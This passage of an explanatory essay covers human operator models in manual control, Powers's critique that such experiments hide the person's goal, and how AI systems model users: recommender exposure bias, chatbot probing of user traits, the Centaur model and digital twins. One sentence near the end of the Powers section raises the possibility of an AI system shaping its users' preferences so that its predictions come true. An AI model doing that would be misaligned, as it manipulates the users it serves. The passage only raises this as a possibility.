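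More recent experiments have measured the response to the target separately. In one, twelve people used a rate control to follow a target that moved in straight ramps. Their response to the target was close to the ideal 1/*Hc* for slow movements but fell short of it for movements faster than about 2 radians per second, and only four of the twelve showed signs of anticipating the target.

Another experiment compared targets made of two, three or four sine waves. In some targets the waves were harmonically related, which made the pattern easier to learn. A linear model predicted equal performance with both kinds, but people did distinctly better with the harmonic ones, and their estimated delay in responding to the target fell almost to zero. The prediction failed because a linear equation doesn't represent how easy a pattern is to learn. The evidence for fully precognitive control is weaker.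 Mulder and colleagues consider most of it indirect, and think that a well-adapted response to errors might explain some of the results.

### The exception and the rule

Mulder and colleagues conclude that their field can model "only the exception in manual control, and not the rule." Drivers can see the road ahead and adapt as conditions change, but compensatory tasks allow neither. Mulder and colleagues compare their field to vision research in the 1950s, when the psychologist James Gibson objected that experimenters made people look at still pictures from a fixed position and then drew conclusions about seeing in general.

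They object to how little the models cover, but accept that the crossover and precision models accurately predict the behavior of well-trained people in the one task researchers developed them for. They have a reason to stress the gaps, since they are arguing for their own research program, but Hall's slow aircraft and the harmonic targets show that the gaps are real.

The gaps are hard to fill because richer tasks let people respond to more things at once. In pursuit control, the stick movement *u* can depend on the target *f*, the error *e* and the machine's position *x*:

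*u* = *Hpt* · *f* + *Hpe* · *e* − *Hpx* · *x*

The error is simply *f* − *x*, so the equation becomes

*u* = (*Hpt* + *Hpe*) · *f* − (*Hpe* + *Hpx*) · *x*

An experiment can measure only the two sums in brackets. If *Hpe* is larger by some amount and the other two are smaller by the same amount, the hand moves exactly the same way. Mulder and colleagues object that optimal control models have too many parameters, but this objection therefore applies in part to their own approach. They acknowledge that pursuit models and detailed models of the muscles both contain more unknowns than the data can determine.

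Their preview model deals with the difficulty by starting from two responses that an experiment can separate. The researchers measured people's responses to the target and to the machine's position, both with no preview and with one second of preview, and then looked for a simple structure that would produce them. In the resulting model, a person looks at two points on the path ahead. The far point, typically 0.6 to 2 seconds ahead, does most of the work. The person compares a smoothed version of the path there with the machine's present position:

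*e*\*(*t*) = *Kf* · *f*smooth(*t* + *τf*) − *x*(*t*)

The person then responds to *e*\* as someone in a compensatory task responds to the ordinary error. The gain *Kf* shows how closely the person tries to follow the path. If *Kf* is zero, the person ignores the path and only steadies the machine. If *Kf* is one and there is no looking ahead or smoothing, *e*\* is the ordinary error and the model reduces to the precision model. The model can also include a response to fast wiggles in the path, based on the near point, which is typically 0.1 to 0.9 seconds ahead.

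This model extends the older theory to a task more like driving, and each of its parameters has a plain meaning, but it is still a model of laboratory tracking. When Mulder and colleagues described it, they were still working out rules for how its parameters change with the machine and the target, and had not yet included the perspective view of a real road or the feeling of motion.

### When the machine changes

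A pilot whose controls partly fail has to learn how the aircraft now responds while flying it. McRuer and Krendel report that when a position control suddenly changes its gain, people respond correctly within about half a second and steady the error within about a second. If it suddenly becomes an acceleration control, they notice and react within about a second, but oscillations of 6 to 20 seconds are not uncommon while they learn to handle it. McRuer and Krendel had only improvised models for such switches, and thought the pilot's rules for switching were not fully understood.

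The optimal control model can handle machines that change in a known way. David Kleinman, one of its inventors, describes a test with anti-aircraft gunners in *Towards Modeling Human Information Processing and Control in Economic Systems* (1974). The dynamics of the gunsight and mount changed during each run, and the gunners did not know the target's path in advance. The model's predictions of the average error and its spread agreed well with ten recorded runs. Kleinman had used the same values for human delay and noise in models of hovering and landing aircraft, so they were not specific to this task. But the modelers gave the simulated gunner a good approximation of the changing dynamics from the start. The test therefore shows how well people control a changing machine they already understand, but not how they learn its dynamics.

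Later researchers tried to follow the adjustment as it happens. Mulder and colleagues show early results from a tracking task in which the machine changed, about 40 seconds in, from roughly a rate control to roughly an acceleration control. They used a Kalman filter to estimate the operator's gains from moment to moment, not as a model of the operator. After the change, the operator responded less to the size of the error and more to its rate of change, as the crossover model predicts.

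The estimates also showed things the model does not predict. They differed considerably between three runs of the same task, they drifted when nothing had changed, and people adjusted later than an ideal controller would. Some of this may be noise, since the main difficulty with such methods is picking out brief changes from noisy records. But a fit that assumes constant behavior averages out real changes, so decades of good fits do not show that operators' behavior was constant. Mulder and colleagues think the assumption of constant behavior needs checking even in ordinary pursuit and preview tasks. In extreme cases, such as loss of control of an aircraft, they expect the operator's behavior to be nonlinear as well as changing.

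### Pilot-induced oscillation

Accurate prediction matters most when the pilot's own corrections endanger the aircraft. In a *pilot-induced oscillation*, the nose might rise and the pilot push the stick forward. The aircraft responds late, so the pilot pushes harder. By the time the nose comes down, the correction is too large, and the pilot pulls back, again too late and too hard. In the crossover model, this happens when the loop between pilot and aircraft reaches its stability limit. A gentler response would restore stability, but a pilot close to the ground has good reason to respond more strongly.

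Large stick movements can bring the loop to this point even when small ones are safe, because a control surface can move only so fast. If the pilot's movements require up to twice the surface's top speed, the surface travels back and forth at its limit and lags about 38 degrees behind the command. That lag would use up most of a comfortable 44-degree margin. The surface also travels less far than the pilot intended. The weaker correction would help steady the loop, but the pilot reacts by moving the stick further. A linear model does not capture this effect because it assigns the same lag to large and small movements.

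In 1989 the Gripen, a new Swedish fighter with computerized flight controls, swung violently from side to side while landing and crashed. According to *The Gripen*, an account by the aviation museum Aeroseum, the aircraft rolled over and over on the ground, but the pilot, Lars Rådeström, survived with a broken arm because the cockpit held. Investigators found that the pilot and the flight control system had begun to counteract each other.

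Another Gripen crashed at Långholmen in Stockholm on 8 August 1993 (Statens haverikommission's accident report, *Rapport ML 1993:3*, 1993). The Swedish government then appointed a parliamentary commission to examine the whole project. According to a summary in FV-nytt (1994), the Swedish air force's magazine, the commission found that the authorities had kept the government adequately informed, but that the government should have told parliament more clearly about problems with the control system in the years before the 1989 crash. The commission also thought that the manufacturer and the procurement agency had since strengthened their expertise enough to design a good control system.

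Officials therefore knew of control problems before the first crash, although anyone who knew of them may not have calculated that particular oscillation. The general mechanism was well known. McRuer and Krendel's bibliography includes analyses of pilot-induced oscillations in the A4D-2 attack aircraft (1957) and the X-15 rocket plane (1961). Designers could use the models to calculate how much delay a control loop can tolerate, and so identify an aircraft at risk.

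The models are much worse at predicting when an oscillation will start or how it will develop. An oscillation can begin with a sudden change in the aircraft or in how hard the pilot is trying, and the first few swings may be over within the 5 to 10 seconds that the linear description needs. Once the swings become regular, the pilot can anticipate them. McRuer and Krendel list these oscillations among the patterns a pilot might learn to reproduce, and a pilot who does so is no longer only reacting to the error.

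The National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997) uses the term "aircraft-pilot coupling" for rare, unintended departures from the intended flight path that result from anomalous interactions between pilot and aircraft. The term covers pilot-induced oscillation as well as cases in which the aircraft diverges without oscillating. The study cites the 1993 Gripen crash as a well-documented case without oscillation, which a check for growing oscillations could miss. Engineers had by then been publishing analyses of pilot-induced oscillation for forty years, but the study found that design requirements and procedures still neither ruled out aircraft-pilot coupling nor ensured that anyone would recognize it when it occurred.

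### An economy as the controlled element

In 1973 Kleinman suggested to a workshop of economists that the optimal control model might describe a person who sets the price of a commodity or regulates a country's money supply. Like a pilot, such a person watches noisy indicators, estimates the state of a system, and acts to bring it back toward a goal. Economists already used quadratic cost functions like the model's.

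Kleinman thought the internal model would be the most useful part. If a person's internal model is accurate, their observations differ from their expectations only by random noise. An error in the model adds a pattern to those differences, and the person could learn by revising the model until the pattern disappears. Similarly, an official who kept underestimating inflation would have reason to change their view of what causes it.

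Modeling economic officials this way faced large obstacles, most of which Kleinman described. An aircraft obeys known physical laws, so a modeler can assume that a trained pilot has learned them. Nobody understands an economy that well, so the modeler cannot say what an official's internal model contains. Officials also differ in their goals. Indicators arrive monthly or quarterly, and officials gather information for a long time, act, and then wait for the results. Kleinman noted that people steer submarines and supertankers in much the same way, because these vessels respond slowly.

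Kleinman expected the values for delay and noise in vehicle control to have little relation to those in economic control, where the wait for data is far longer than any delay in the nervous system. He recommended starting with laboratory experiments in which experienced economists controlled something simple, such as the daily price of a commodity, before anyone tried to model the management of a large firm. His paper contains no economic data or economic test of the model.

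## What the models described: the person, the task or the goal

Kleinman did not expect the delays and noise levels he had used for pilots to apply to officials managing an economy. How far an operator model applies in a new setting depends on what it describes. A fact about the person alone, such as the speed of nerve transmission, should hold at any machine, but a fact about how the person works one machine toward one assigned goal may stop holding when the machine or the goal changes.

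### Separating the person from the loop

The regularity in the crossover model is a property of the person and the machine together, because the person adjusts *Hp* to suit *Hc* and only the product of the two keeps its form. The person contributes the ability to adjust and some limits, such as delay, that adjusting can't remove.

The loop's equations show why a careless measurement can return −1/*Hc*, a property of the machine, instead of the person's response. The stick movement *u* is the operator's response to the error *e* plus the remnant *n*, and the error is the target *f* minus the machine's position:

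*u* = *Hp* · *e* + *n*

*e* = *f* − *Hc* · *u*

If the target stays at zero, the second equation becomes *e* = −*Hc* · *u*, which rearranges to

*u* = −(1/*Hc*) · *e*

This holds whatever the person does, because the machine alone turns stick movement into error. An engineer who divides the stick record by the error record gets −1/*Hc* from an expert, a novice or a motor that moves the stick at random.

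When the target does move, the same calculation gives a mixture. Let *F* and *N* be the power of the target and of the remnant at some frequency, and let |*Hc*| be the machine's gain there. If the target and the remnant are uncorrelated, the estimate averages out to

estimate = *w* · *Hp* + (1 − *w*) · (−1/*Hc*), where *w* = *F* / (*F* + |*Hc*|² · *N*)

For example, an operator might have a gain of 4 and no delay, and use a rate control with *Kc* = 1. At a frequency of 4 radians per second, −1/*Hc* also has a gain of 4 but lags by a quarter of a cycle. If *w* is one half, the mixture has a gain of about 2.8 and lags by an eighth of a cycle, or 0.2 seconds. The engineer would report an ordinary human reaction time, even though this operator has no delay. Comparing both records with the target avoids this error.

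Richer models can go wrong in more ways. In *Constraints in Identification of Multi-Loop Feedforward Human Control Models*, Drop, Pool and colleagues (2016) simulated the human operator, so they knew the correct answer. One simulated operator reacted only to the error and never directly to the target. The researchers ran it with fifty different samples of random remnant and fitted general-purpose equations to the results. The fits accounted for about 98 percent of the variation in the control movements, but two standard criteria for rejecting needlessly complex equations failed to reject some that included a direct response to the target. This spurious response looked much like a real one, only weaker and with its sign reversed. Drop and colleagues point out that the reversed sign reveals the mistake only to someone who knows the true model, which nobody does for a real person. A two-stage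 method meant to remove the bias caused by the feedback loop was less accurate than a simpler method that ignores it.

### The behavioral illusion

Powers (1978), who wanted to rebuild psychology on control theory, described a related mistake in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*. He thought that many experiments had measured the environment instead of the organism, which can happen even when the experimenter supplies an outside signal.

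Suppose that the target is still and a disturbance *d*, such as a gust of wind, pushes the machine off course. The error is now −(*Hc* · *u* + *d*). Anyone who keeps it near zero has to move the stick so that

*u* ≈ −*d* / *Hc*

An observer who records the gusts and the stick movements will find a precise law connecting them. The law does not contain *Hp*, although it looks like a law of behavior. Powers called this the *behavioral illusion*. In his example, a bird whose eyes are fixed in its head turns its head to follow a bug. The head's movement matches the bug's almost perfectly, but the match follows from the geometry of keeping an image centered and reveals very little about the bird's nervous system.

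He demonstrated the effect with practiced participants who used a handle to hold a cursor still on a screen while a computer added a hidden, slowly varying disturbance. When the computer also distorted the link between handle and cursor, the relation between disturbance and handle changed to match the inverse of the distortion, and the cursor stayed as steady as before, within about 2 percent of full scale. Most participants noticed nothing. In a harsher version, the link reversed direction near the center of the screen. A few participants complained that the handle was broken, but then performed as well as everyone else.

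In these experiments, the handle typically correlated at more than 0.99 with the disturbance, which nobody could see, and usually at less than 0.1 with the steady cursor, which was the only thing that could have guided the hand. An experimenter who looked for causes by correlation would therefore wrongly rule out the cursor.

The illusion depends on how fast the disturbance changes. The full relation is

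*u* = −[*Hp* / (1 + *Hp* · *Hc*)] · *d*

and *Hp* drops out only where the product *Hp* · *Hc* is large. Take a loop with a crossover frequency of 4 radians per second and leave out its delay. For a disturbance ten times slower than that, doubling the person's gain changes the size of the stick movement by less than half a percent. At the crossover frequency, it changes it by about 26 percent. Powers kept his disturbances below about 0.2 cycles per second, or 1.3 radians per second, and said that his analysis did not encroach on engineering psychology. Engineers took their most important measurements near crossover, where the person's gain and delay do make a difference.

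Behavior can therefore change a great deal while the person stays the same. In a common experiment, an animal gets one food pellet for every *n* presses of a lever. If the animal acts to keep its food arriving at a fixed rate, it has to press twice as fast when *n* doubles. If the experimenter also gives it free pellets, it should press less, and stop once the free food alone arrives at that rate. Powers reports that animals behave this way. An observer who knew only the pressing rate might think the animal had become more motivated and then lost interest.

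### Machines designed for simple behavior

Engineers were trying to build machines that people could control well, so the machines on which they studied people were not a random selection. One influential school held that such machines should require very little of the operator. In *A Design Philosophy for Man-Machine Control Systems*, Birmingham and Taylor (1954) observed that people respond more precisely and less variably when their task is simpler, at least for short periods. They concluded that designers should arrange the machinery so that the human "need act only as a simple amplifier," which in the notation used here means that *Hp* is a plain gain.

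They proposed two ways to do this. One, *unburdening*, relieves the operator of integrating. If the designer adds an integrator to a position control, the control becomes a rate control, so the operator only has to respond in proportion to the error.

*Quickening* relieves the operator of supplying lead, by giving immediate knowledge of the effects of each movement. The display adds the machine's speed, and sometimes its acceleration, to its position *x* before comparing it with the target:

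displayed error = *f* − (*x* + *k*₂ · *x*′ + *k*₃ · *x*″)

For an acceleration control with *k*₂ = 0.5 and *k*₃ = 0, the operator in effect controls (1 + 0.5*jω*) / (*jω*)² instead of 1 / (*jω*)². Above about 2 radians per second, the combination behaves like a rate control, which needs only a gain from the operator.

Verdi, Ornstein and colleagues (1965), in *Effects of Display Quickening on Human Transfer Functions*, measured how quickening changed operators' responses. Ten aircraft company employees with no flying or tracking experience used an acceleration control in two directions at once and practiced for 100 one-minute trials with each display. Without quickening, they supplied an average lead of about 0.6 seconds from side to side and 0.9 seconds forward and back. When the display included speed, the lead fell to between 0.10 and 0.15 seconds and roughly canceled the operators' own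 lag, so their response was nearly flat, like an amplifier's. When the display also included acceleration, the lead almost disappeared and they smoothed the error instead, as the crossover model predicts.

Quickening also made the operators more alike by removing a large difference in their side-to-side leads. Without it, these leads ranged from 0.30 to 1.02 seconds. With speed and acceleration on the display, at the smaller of the two speed settings tested, no operator's side-to-side lead exceeded 0.014 seconds. Their gains still differed by a factor of 2.5, so the operators were not interchangeable.

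This had a cost. The table gives the average error scores from a later set of trials, added over the two directions.

| What the display included | Error on the display | True error |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Position and speed | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Position, speed and acceleration | 0.06 | 0.35 |

The differences between 0.07 and 0.06 and between 0.19 and 0.24 could be due to chance, but overall the operators clearly got better at centering the dot and worse at following the target. When the displayed error is zero, the true error equals *k*₂ · *x*′ + *k*₃ · *x*″. If the target moves steadily at 10 millimeters per second and *k*₂ is 0.5, an operator who keeps the dot perfectly centered is 5 millimeters off target. To do better, the operator would have to hold the dot off center by an amount that keeps changing. A meter showed the operators their true error after every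 trial, but this feedback was not enough to overcome the problem.

According to Verdi and colleagues, Birmingham and Taylor had already called for a correcting circuit whenever a target does more than jump from one position to another. Neal (1996), in *Evaluation of a Display with Both Quickened and Status*, still considered it a severe limitation that quickened displays do not show the actual error.

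Engineers thus produced some of the predictability they measured. They simplified the machines, and pilots behaved most linearly in the aircraft they rated as good. Experimenters preferred random-looking targets, which nobody could anticipate. But operators also adjusted in a regular way to the display without quickening, which left the difficult part of the task to them. Design reduced the variety of behavior a model had to cover, and people's own adaptation accounted for much of the remaining regularity.

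### Whose goal the experiment contained

Powers also objected that tracking experiments hide the operator's purpose. His argument has four premises:

1. A control system acts to bring what it senses to the level that its reference signal specifies.
2. The user of a machine sets its reference signal from outside. In a person, processes inside the person set it, and nobody else has direct access to it.
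3. In a tracking experiment, the experimenter asks the person to adopt a particular reference, such as keeping the dot on the mark. If the person does something else, the experimenter can only stop and explain the task again.
4. The analysis then treats any distance between the dot and the mark as the person's error.

The experiment therefore cannot reveal the person's ability to choose a different reference. The equations describe the experimenter's purpose, which the person has agreed to pursue.

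Powers thought the vocabulary of control engineering misled behavioral scientists. Wiener's widely copied 1948 diagram labels the reference signal "input" because the user of a machine feeds it in. In *The Dispute Over Control Theory* (1993), Powers explains that behavioral scientists naturally read "input" as sensory input and "output" as behavior, and so take the diagram for a stimulus-response device with a feedback loop added.

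A small change to the equation shows what gets lost. Suppose the person wants the displayed error to be *r* instead of zero, like a pilot who holds the artificial horizon off its mark in order to descend. Then

*u* = *Hp* · (*e* − *r*) + *n* = *Hp* · *e* + (*n* − *Hp* · *r*)

An engineer who assumes that *r* is zero will count everything in the last bracket as remnant. If the person's goal changes during the run, independently of the target, the effects of that change look like noise. Such changes probably explain little of the remnant in ordinary tracking data, since practiced operators had no reason to ignore their instructions. But if they had ignored them, the standard analysis could not have detected it.

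Powers tried to show people choosing the goal. In one experiment he asked them to hold the cursor at a position they picked themselves, and they did so as accurately as before. In another, the screen showed four cursors, each with its own hidden disturbance. The handle moved all four equally, two of them in the opposite direction to the others. People could pick any one and hold it still while the other three wandered. They could also hold a relation constant, for example by keeping two cursors level or three in a straight line. Powers counted at least 16 such possibilities. The apparatus was the same for every possibility, so it could not have determined which one a person chose.

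He could identify the chosen cursor afterward. For each cursor, he calculated how much it would vary if the handle and the disturbance moved independently, and compared this with how much it actually varied. A cursor that was far steadier than expected was probably the one being controlled. To check, he covered it with cardboard, and the control disappeared. Covering the other cursors had no effect.

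These demonstrations support the claim that the person selects the goal, though Powers had invited people to choose and described the experiments only in general terms. His second premise is less secure. If instructions reliably lead people to adopt a goal, other people can influence the reference signal even though they cannot set it directly as they would set a thermostat. The argument still holds if "no direct access" means only that outside influence has to work through the person's own processes, such as understanding a request and agreeing to it. On that reading, however, being internal does not necessarily protect a goal from outside influence.

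The engineers had a good reply to part of the criticism. They claimed to describe behavior in a particular task, and McRuer and Krendel wrote that a change of conditions calls for a new description. They kept the purpose the same from machine to machine so that they could attribute any change in behavior to the machine. They described the pilot as an active and knowledgeable component whose actions express judgments about what counts as good performance, and wrote, "In every sense he is in control." Powers himself conceded that for someone who wants a gunner to hit a target, the confusion amounts to "nothing worse than a few mislabelings having no practical consequences."

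This answers the charge that the engineers misunderstood their own subject, but it does not refute Powers's conclusion. An experiment that keeps the goal constant cannot provide evidence about how people choose or change goals. The optimal control model does not provide that evidence either, because the modeler has to supply the cost function that represents the goal.

### Predicting an action, predicting a goal and changing a goal

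In the four-cursor experiment, an observer who knows that someone is holding the third cursor still, and who can see the hidden disturbance, can predict the handle's movement almost perfectly. The observer needs a good description of the apparatus but very little knowledge of the person. Near the limits of control, the observer also needs the person's gain and delay, which the engineers' models supply.

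The equations for the handle can't predict which cursor the person will choose, because they apply equally well to every choice. Powers's test can identify the goal only after the person has started acting on it. To forecast the choice, the observer would need other evidence, such as what the person chose last time or hopes to gain.

The experimenter can change the person's goal without either kind of prediction by asking them to switch to the first cursor. This requires no theory of why people comply. Covering the third cursor would also end the person's control of it, but only because they could no longer see it, and they might still want to keep it steady.

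The engineers' successes are evidence that people's actions can be predicted when the goal is known. The engineers knew the goal because they had assigned it, and a forecaster who can influence goals has the same advantage. An experimenter who asks a person to hold the first cursor and predicts that they will do so will usually be right, without having learned what the person would have chosen otherwise. Similarly, when an AI system both predicts its users' choices and influences their preferences, its predictions could be accurate because it knew what they already wanted or because it changed what they wanted.

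## How AI systems model their users, and how accurately

The engineers who modeled gunners and pilots chose the form of an equation and fitted a few numbers to it. Developers of AI systems mostly leave the form open and train a large model on records of behavior until it predicts that behavior well. Recommenders predict what a person will click or watch. Chatbots infer things about a person from conversation. Simulators are language models that researchers train or instruct to respond as people would. Accuracy depends heavily on whether the system is predicting people on average or one particular person, and on how closely the test resembles the training data.

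### Recommenders and their logs

A recommender learns from a log of what people did with the items it showed them. In a common design, the system keeps a list of numbers for each user and each item, and combines the two lists to predict how likely the user is to click or how long they will watch. Training adjusts the numbers until the predictions match the log. The user's list is a model of that user, although its individual numbers need not mean anything.

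*Causal Inference in Recommender Systems* (2022) reports that developers typically treat past interactions as an accurate record of what users like. But users could click only on what an earlier version of the recommender showed them. The resulting error is called *exposure bias*, though some researchers call it "previous model bias," according to the survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020).

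Suppose a listener likes jazz and folk equally and plays half the songs shown from each genre. If the recommender shows 90 jazz songs and 10 folk songs, the log will contain 45 jazz plays and 5 folk plays. A model that only counts plays will rate jazz nine times as high as folk. If the recommender then divides its next 100 recommendations in proportion to plays, it will show 90 jazz songs and 10 folk songs again, and the new plays will appear to support the mistaken rating.

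Dividing plays by showings solves this example, because both rates come out at one half. It fails when items compete for attention. A standard model of choice, the multinomial logit, gives each item *i* a positive weight *wi* and predicts

P(choosing *i*) = *wi* / (sum of the weights of all items shown)

Listeners choose a folk song of weight 1 half the time when it appears beside another song of weight 1, but only a fifth of the time when it appears beside a song of weight 4. Their taste is the same in both cases, and the model can recover it only if its data include what else was on the screen.

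Beinke (2024), in *The Relevance of Item-Co-Exposure For Exposure Bias Mitigation*, tested choice models of this family in a controlled online study that collected both biased and unbiased choices from people, and found that the models reduced exposure bias effectively. The study also confirmed that showing an item next to more or less popular ones can significantly distort later recommendations. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) defines a model as resistant to exposure bias if the options it showed do not affect the rankings it eventually reaches, but notes that these rankings can still be wrong for other reasons. For example, people also click on whatever is at the top of a list or follow the crowd against their own judgment.

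No formula can recover a person's taste for items the system never showed them. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) describes the broader problem of telling which choices come from users' true preferences and which from the recommendations. Control engineers solved a similar problem by comparing the operator's movements with a target that nothing in the loop could affect. A recommender can do something similar by showing some items at random, but users will then see more items they do not want.

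Click logs reflect both what users like and what they were shown. A recommender can predict clicks well without separating the two, as long as it keeps showing similar lists. Failing to separate them leads to errors when the lists change, or when someone treats predicted clicks as a measure of what people want.

### What a chatbot represents about its user

A chatbot learns about its user from text. Developers train a language model to predict the next word in a vast body of writing, and information about the writer improves that prediction. Some chatbots also have a memory, which saves notes or passages from earlier conversations and adds them to the text that the language model processes in a new one. The chatbot's model of its user is then partly in the saved text, which a person could read, and partly in the *hidden state*, the numbers that the language model computes as it processes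 text.

To read a hidden state, researchers use a *probe*, a small classifier that they train on conversations in which they already know the user's trait. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) applied probes to the chatbot LLaMa2Chat. If *x* is the hidden state and *θ*read is the probe's list of weights, the reading is

σ(*x* · *θ*read)

where σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1, such as the probability that the user is an older adult. To edit the user model, the researchers shifted the hidden state in a chosen direction:

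edited state = *x* + *N* · *θ*control

Here *N* sets the size of the shift. The researchers trained a separate probe to supply *θ*control. This probe changed the chatbot's behavior more effectively than the reading probe, even though the reading probe classified users more accurately. They suggest that shifting along the reading direction produces hidden states unlike any that occur in normal use.

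*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found the same split for truthfulness and sentiment. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the direction that best detected the concept differed from the one that best changed it. The best direction for changing it was closer to a simple difference between averages. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) used such differences to edit 13 user attributes in three open models, subtracting the average representation of one class of users from that of another. It also compressed each hidden state into a "user vector," from which probes could recover the attributes almost as well as from the full state.

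A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the chatbot uses it. Researchers can test this by editing the representation of age, for example, and checking whether the replies change. Powers covered cursors with cardboard for much the same reason, to find out which one a person was controlling. Neither probing nor editing establishes that the chatbot's guess about the user is right.

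*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) had language models use samples of people's writing to guess their answers to personality questionnaires, then compared the guesses with the real answers. In many configurations, the average error was low because the models stayed close to typical answers. If most people score near 3 on a five-point scale, a model that answers 3 for everyone will usually be close, but it won't distinguish one person from another. There were clear signs of predicting individual differences only for certain models and traits, most convincingly with GPT-4.

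### Centaur and its critics

The best-known simulator is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They built it by further training, or *fine-tuning*, Llama 3.1, an open language model with 70 billion parameters. They trained it on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments written out as text, with about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. The training penalized only errors in predicting these people's responses.

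The researchers kept 10 percent of participants out of the training and had Centaur predict each of their choices from the instructions and everything that had happened up to that point. The score is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, Llama without the extra training 0.58, and established psychological models 0.56. So Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64 percent, compared with 57 percent for the psychological models, and it beat them in all but one experiment.

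Part of this advantage comes from how the comparison was set up. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that psychologists usually fit their models to each participant separately. In this comparison, each psychological model used a single set of parameters for everyone, while Centaur could adjust its predictions to a participant's earlier choices.

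Centaur also predicted behavior in experiments that were not in its training data (lower scores are better). When a familiar task was given a new story about magic carpets, Centaur scored 0.51 and a psychological model scored 0.61. In a game with three options instead of two, Centaur scored 0.42 and the psychological model 0.98. In logical reasoning, a subject the researchers had deliberately excluded from training, Centaur scored 1.65 and Llama 1.92.

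Critics doubted that Centaur based its predictions on the task. Xie and Zhu raised this objection in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*. Liu and Ding (2025) tested it in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, using the four tasks Centaur had predicted best. When they deleted the instructions, Centaur still beat the psychological models on all four tasks. When they deleted everything except the sequence of choices, Centaur beat those models on two. They also replaced the instructions with a command to always output the letter J, and Centaur still predicted the participants' actual choices fairly well. Liu and Ding took this as evidence that Centaur does not understand instructions.

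The last test is weaker than it looks, because the transcripts showed people who plainly were not pressing J every time, so a good forecaster would also ignore the instruction to do so. The test with choices alone is more worrying, because people often repeat or alternate their choices, and a model can use that habit to predict them without representing the task.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a broader version of these tests on eight models of their own, trained on the same data as Centaur. They removed information from 27 experiments and measured how much of the models' advantage over guessing remained:

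retention = (chance score − score with information removed) / (chance score − original score)

When the researchers removed the instructions, retention was 0.84. When they also replaced what participants saw and the results they received with vague phrases such as "a shape" or "some points," retention fell to −0.12, slightly worse than guessing. When little remained except the participants' choices, it was −0.26. The shortcut that critics found exists in some tasks, but it does not explain the models' accuracy in general.

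In an experiment, the instructions give the participant a goal. Since the instructions have only a small effect, these models evidently infer most of what they need from the participant's situation and earlier behavior, much as Powers worked out which cursor a person was holding still. That works once the person has started to pursue the goal, but it is a poor basis for predicting what the person will do when the goal changes.

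Namazova and colleagues raised a different objection, that predicting the next choice in a real person's record is easier than producing a realistic record from scratch. For example, a person might choose between two options 100 times and switch only once, after noticing that the other option has started to pay better. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice would be right 98 times out of 99, but it would never switch if it were given its own previous choices instead of the person's.

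One test of Centaur used a task in which the better option changed after 50 trials. The choices it had to predict came from a simple learning model rather than from people. Centaur predicted them better than Llama did, but when it generated its own choices and continued from them, it switched less clearly, and in some runs not at all. In a card-sorting test outside its training data, it made far more errors than people did when the rule changed.

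Binz and colleagues had already let Centaur run on its own choices in three tasks. In one of them, participants must balance exploring two options against using the better one. Centaur's average reward was 54.1, close to the human average of 52.8, and it explored about as much as people did. Namazova and colleagues used the same task and found that Centaur did not respond as people do to having more choices left. The similar rewards are compatible with this result, because different patterns of choice can earn the same reward, but the two findings about exploration are hard to reconcile.

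Other critics accept the predictions but reject the conclusion that Centaur is a step toward a theory of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a path toward a model of behavior without cognition, because Centaur proposes no mechanism. The psychologist Jeffery Bowers and colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also argues that matching people's behavior does not show that a model shares their mechanisms. Tracking research had the same problem, since very different accounts of the operator fitted the same hand movements. Oh and Gobet accept this objection and propose a more modest use for such models, which is to estimate how much of people's behavior in an experiment is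 predictable.

### Averages and individuals

A *digital twin* is a language model given information about a real person so that it will answer as that person would. In 2024, Stanford researchers built twins of about 1,000 people from two-hour interviews. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) gives the revised results. The researchers divided each twin's accuracy by how consistently the person repeated their own answers two weeks later. If someone repeats 80 percent of their answers and the twin matches 66 percent, the adjusted accuracy is about 0.83. Twins built from interviews alone averaged about 0.83 on a large social survey, compared with 0.74 for twins given only demographic facts. In economic games, the adjusted accuracy was 0.66. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* cautions that such simulations are not yet reliable.

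Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a much harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They used twins of people who had each answered more than 500 questions, invited the same people back for 19 new studies, and compared the people's answers with their twins' on 164 outcomes. *Accuracy* in the table is one minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale's range. A twin that is one point off on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83. *Correlation* measures how well the twins distinguish people from one another on the same question.

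| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None (language model) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The 500 answers hardly improved accuracy, but they did improve the correlation. Peng and colleagues explain how this can happen using the example of two people of similar background who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. Twins given only demographic facts might both answer 3, while twins given full information might answer 3 and 5. Each twin is one point off in both cases, but the second pair puts the people in the right order. Even so, a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation between people.

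The Stanford researchers reported a much higher correlation, but they calculated it across questions for each person. If nearly everyone agrees with some statements and disagrees with others, predictions based only on this pattern will correlate well with anybody's answers.

The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and they were closer to the answers the same language model gave with no personal information than to those of the people they represented. The twins tended to give perfect answers to factual questions that people got wrong. Their average answers differed from the human averages by about a third of a standard deviation, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from surveying roughly ten people.

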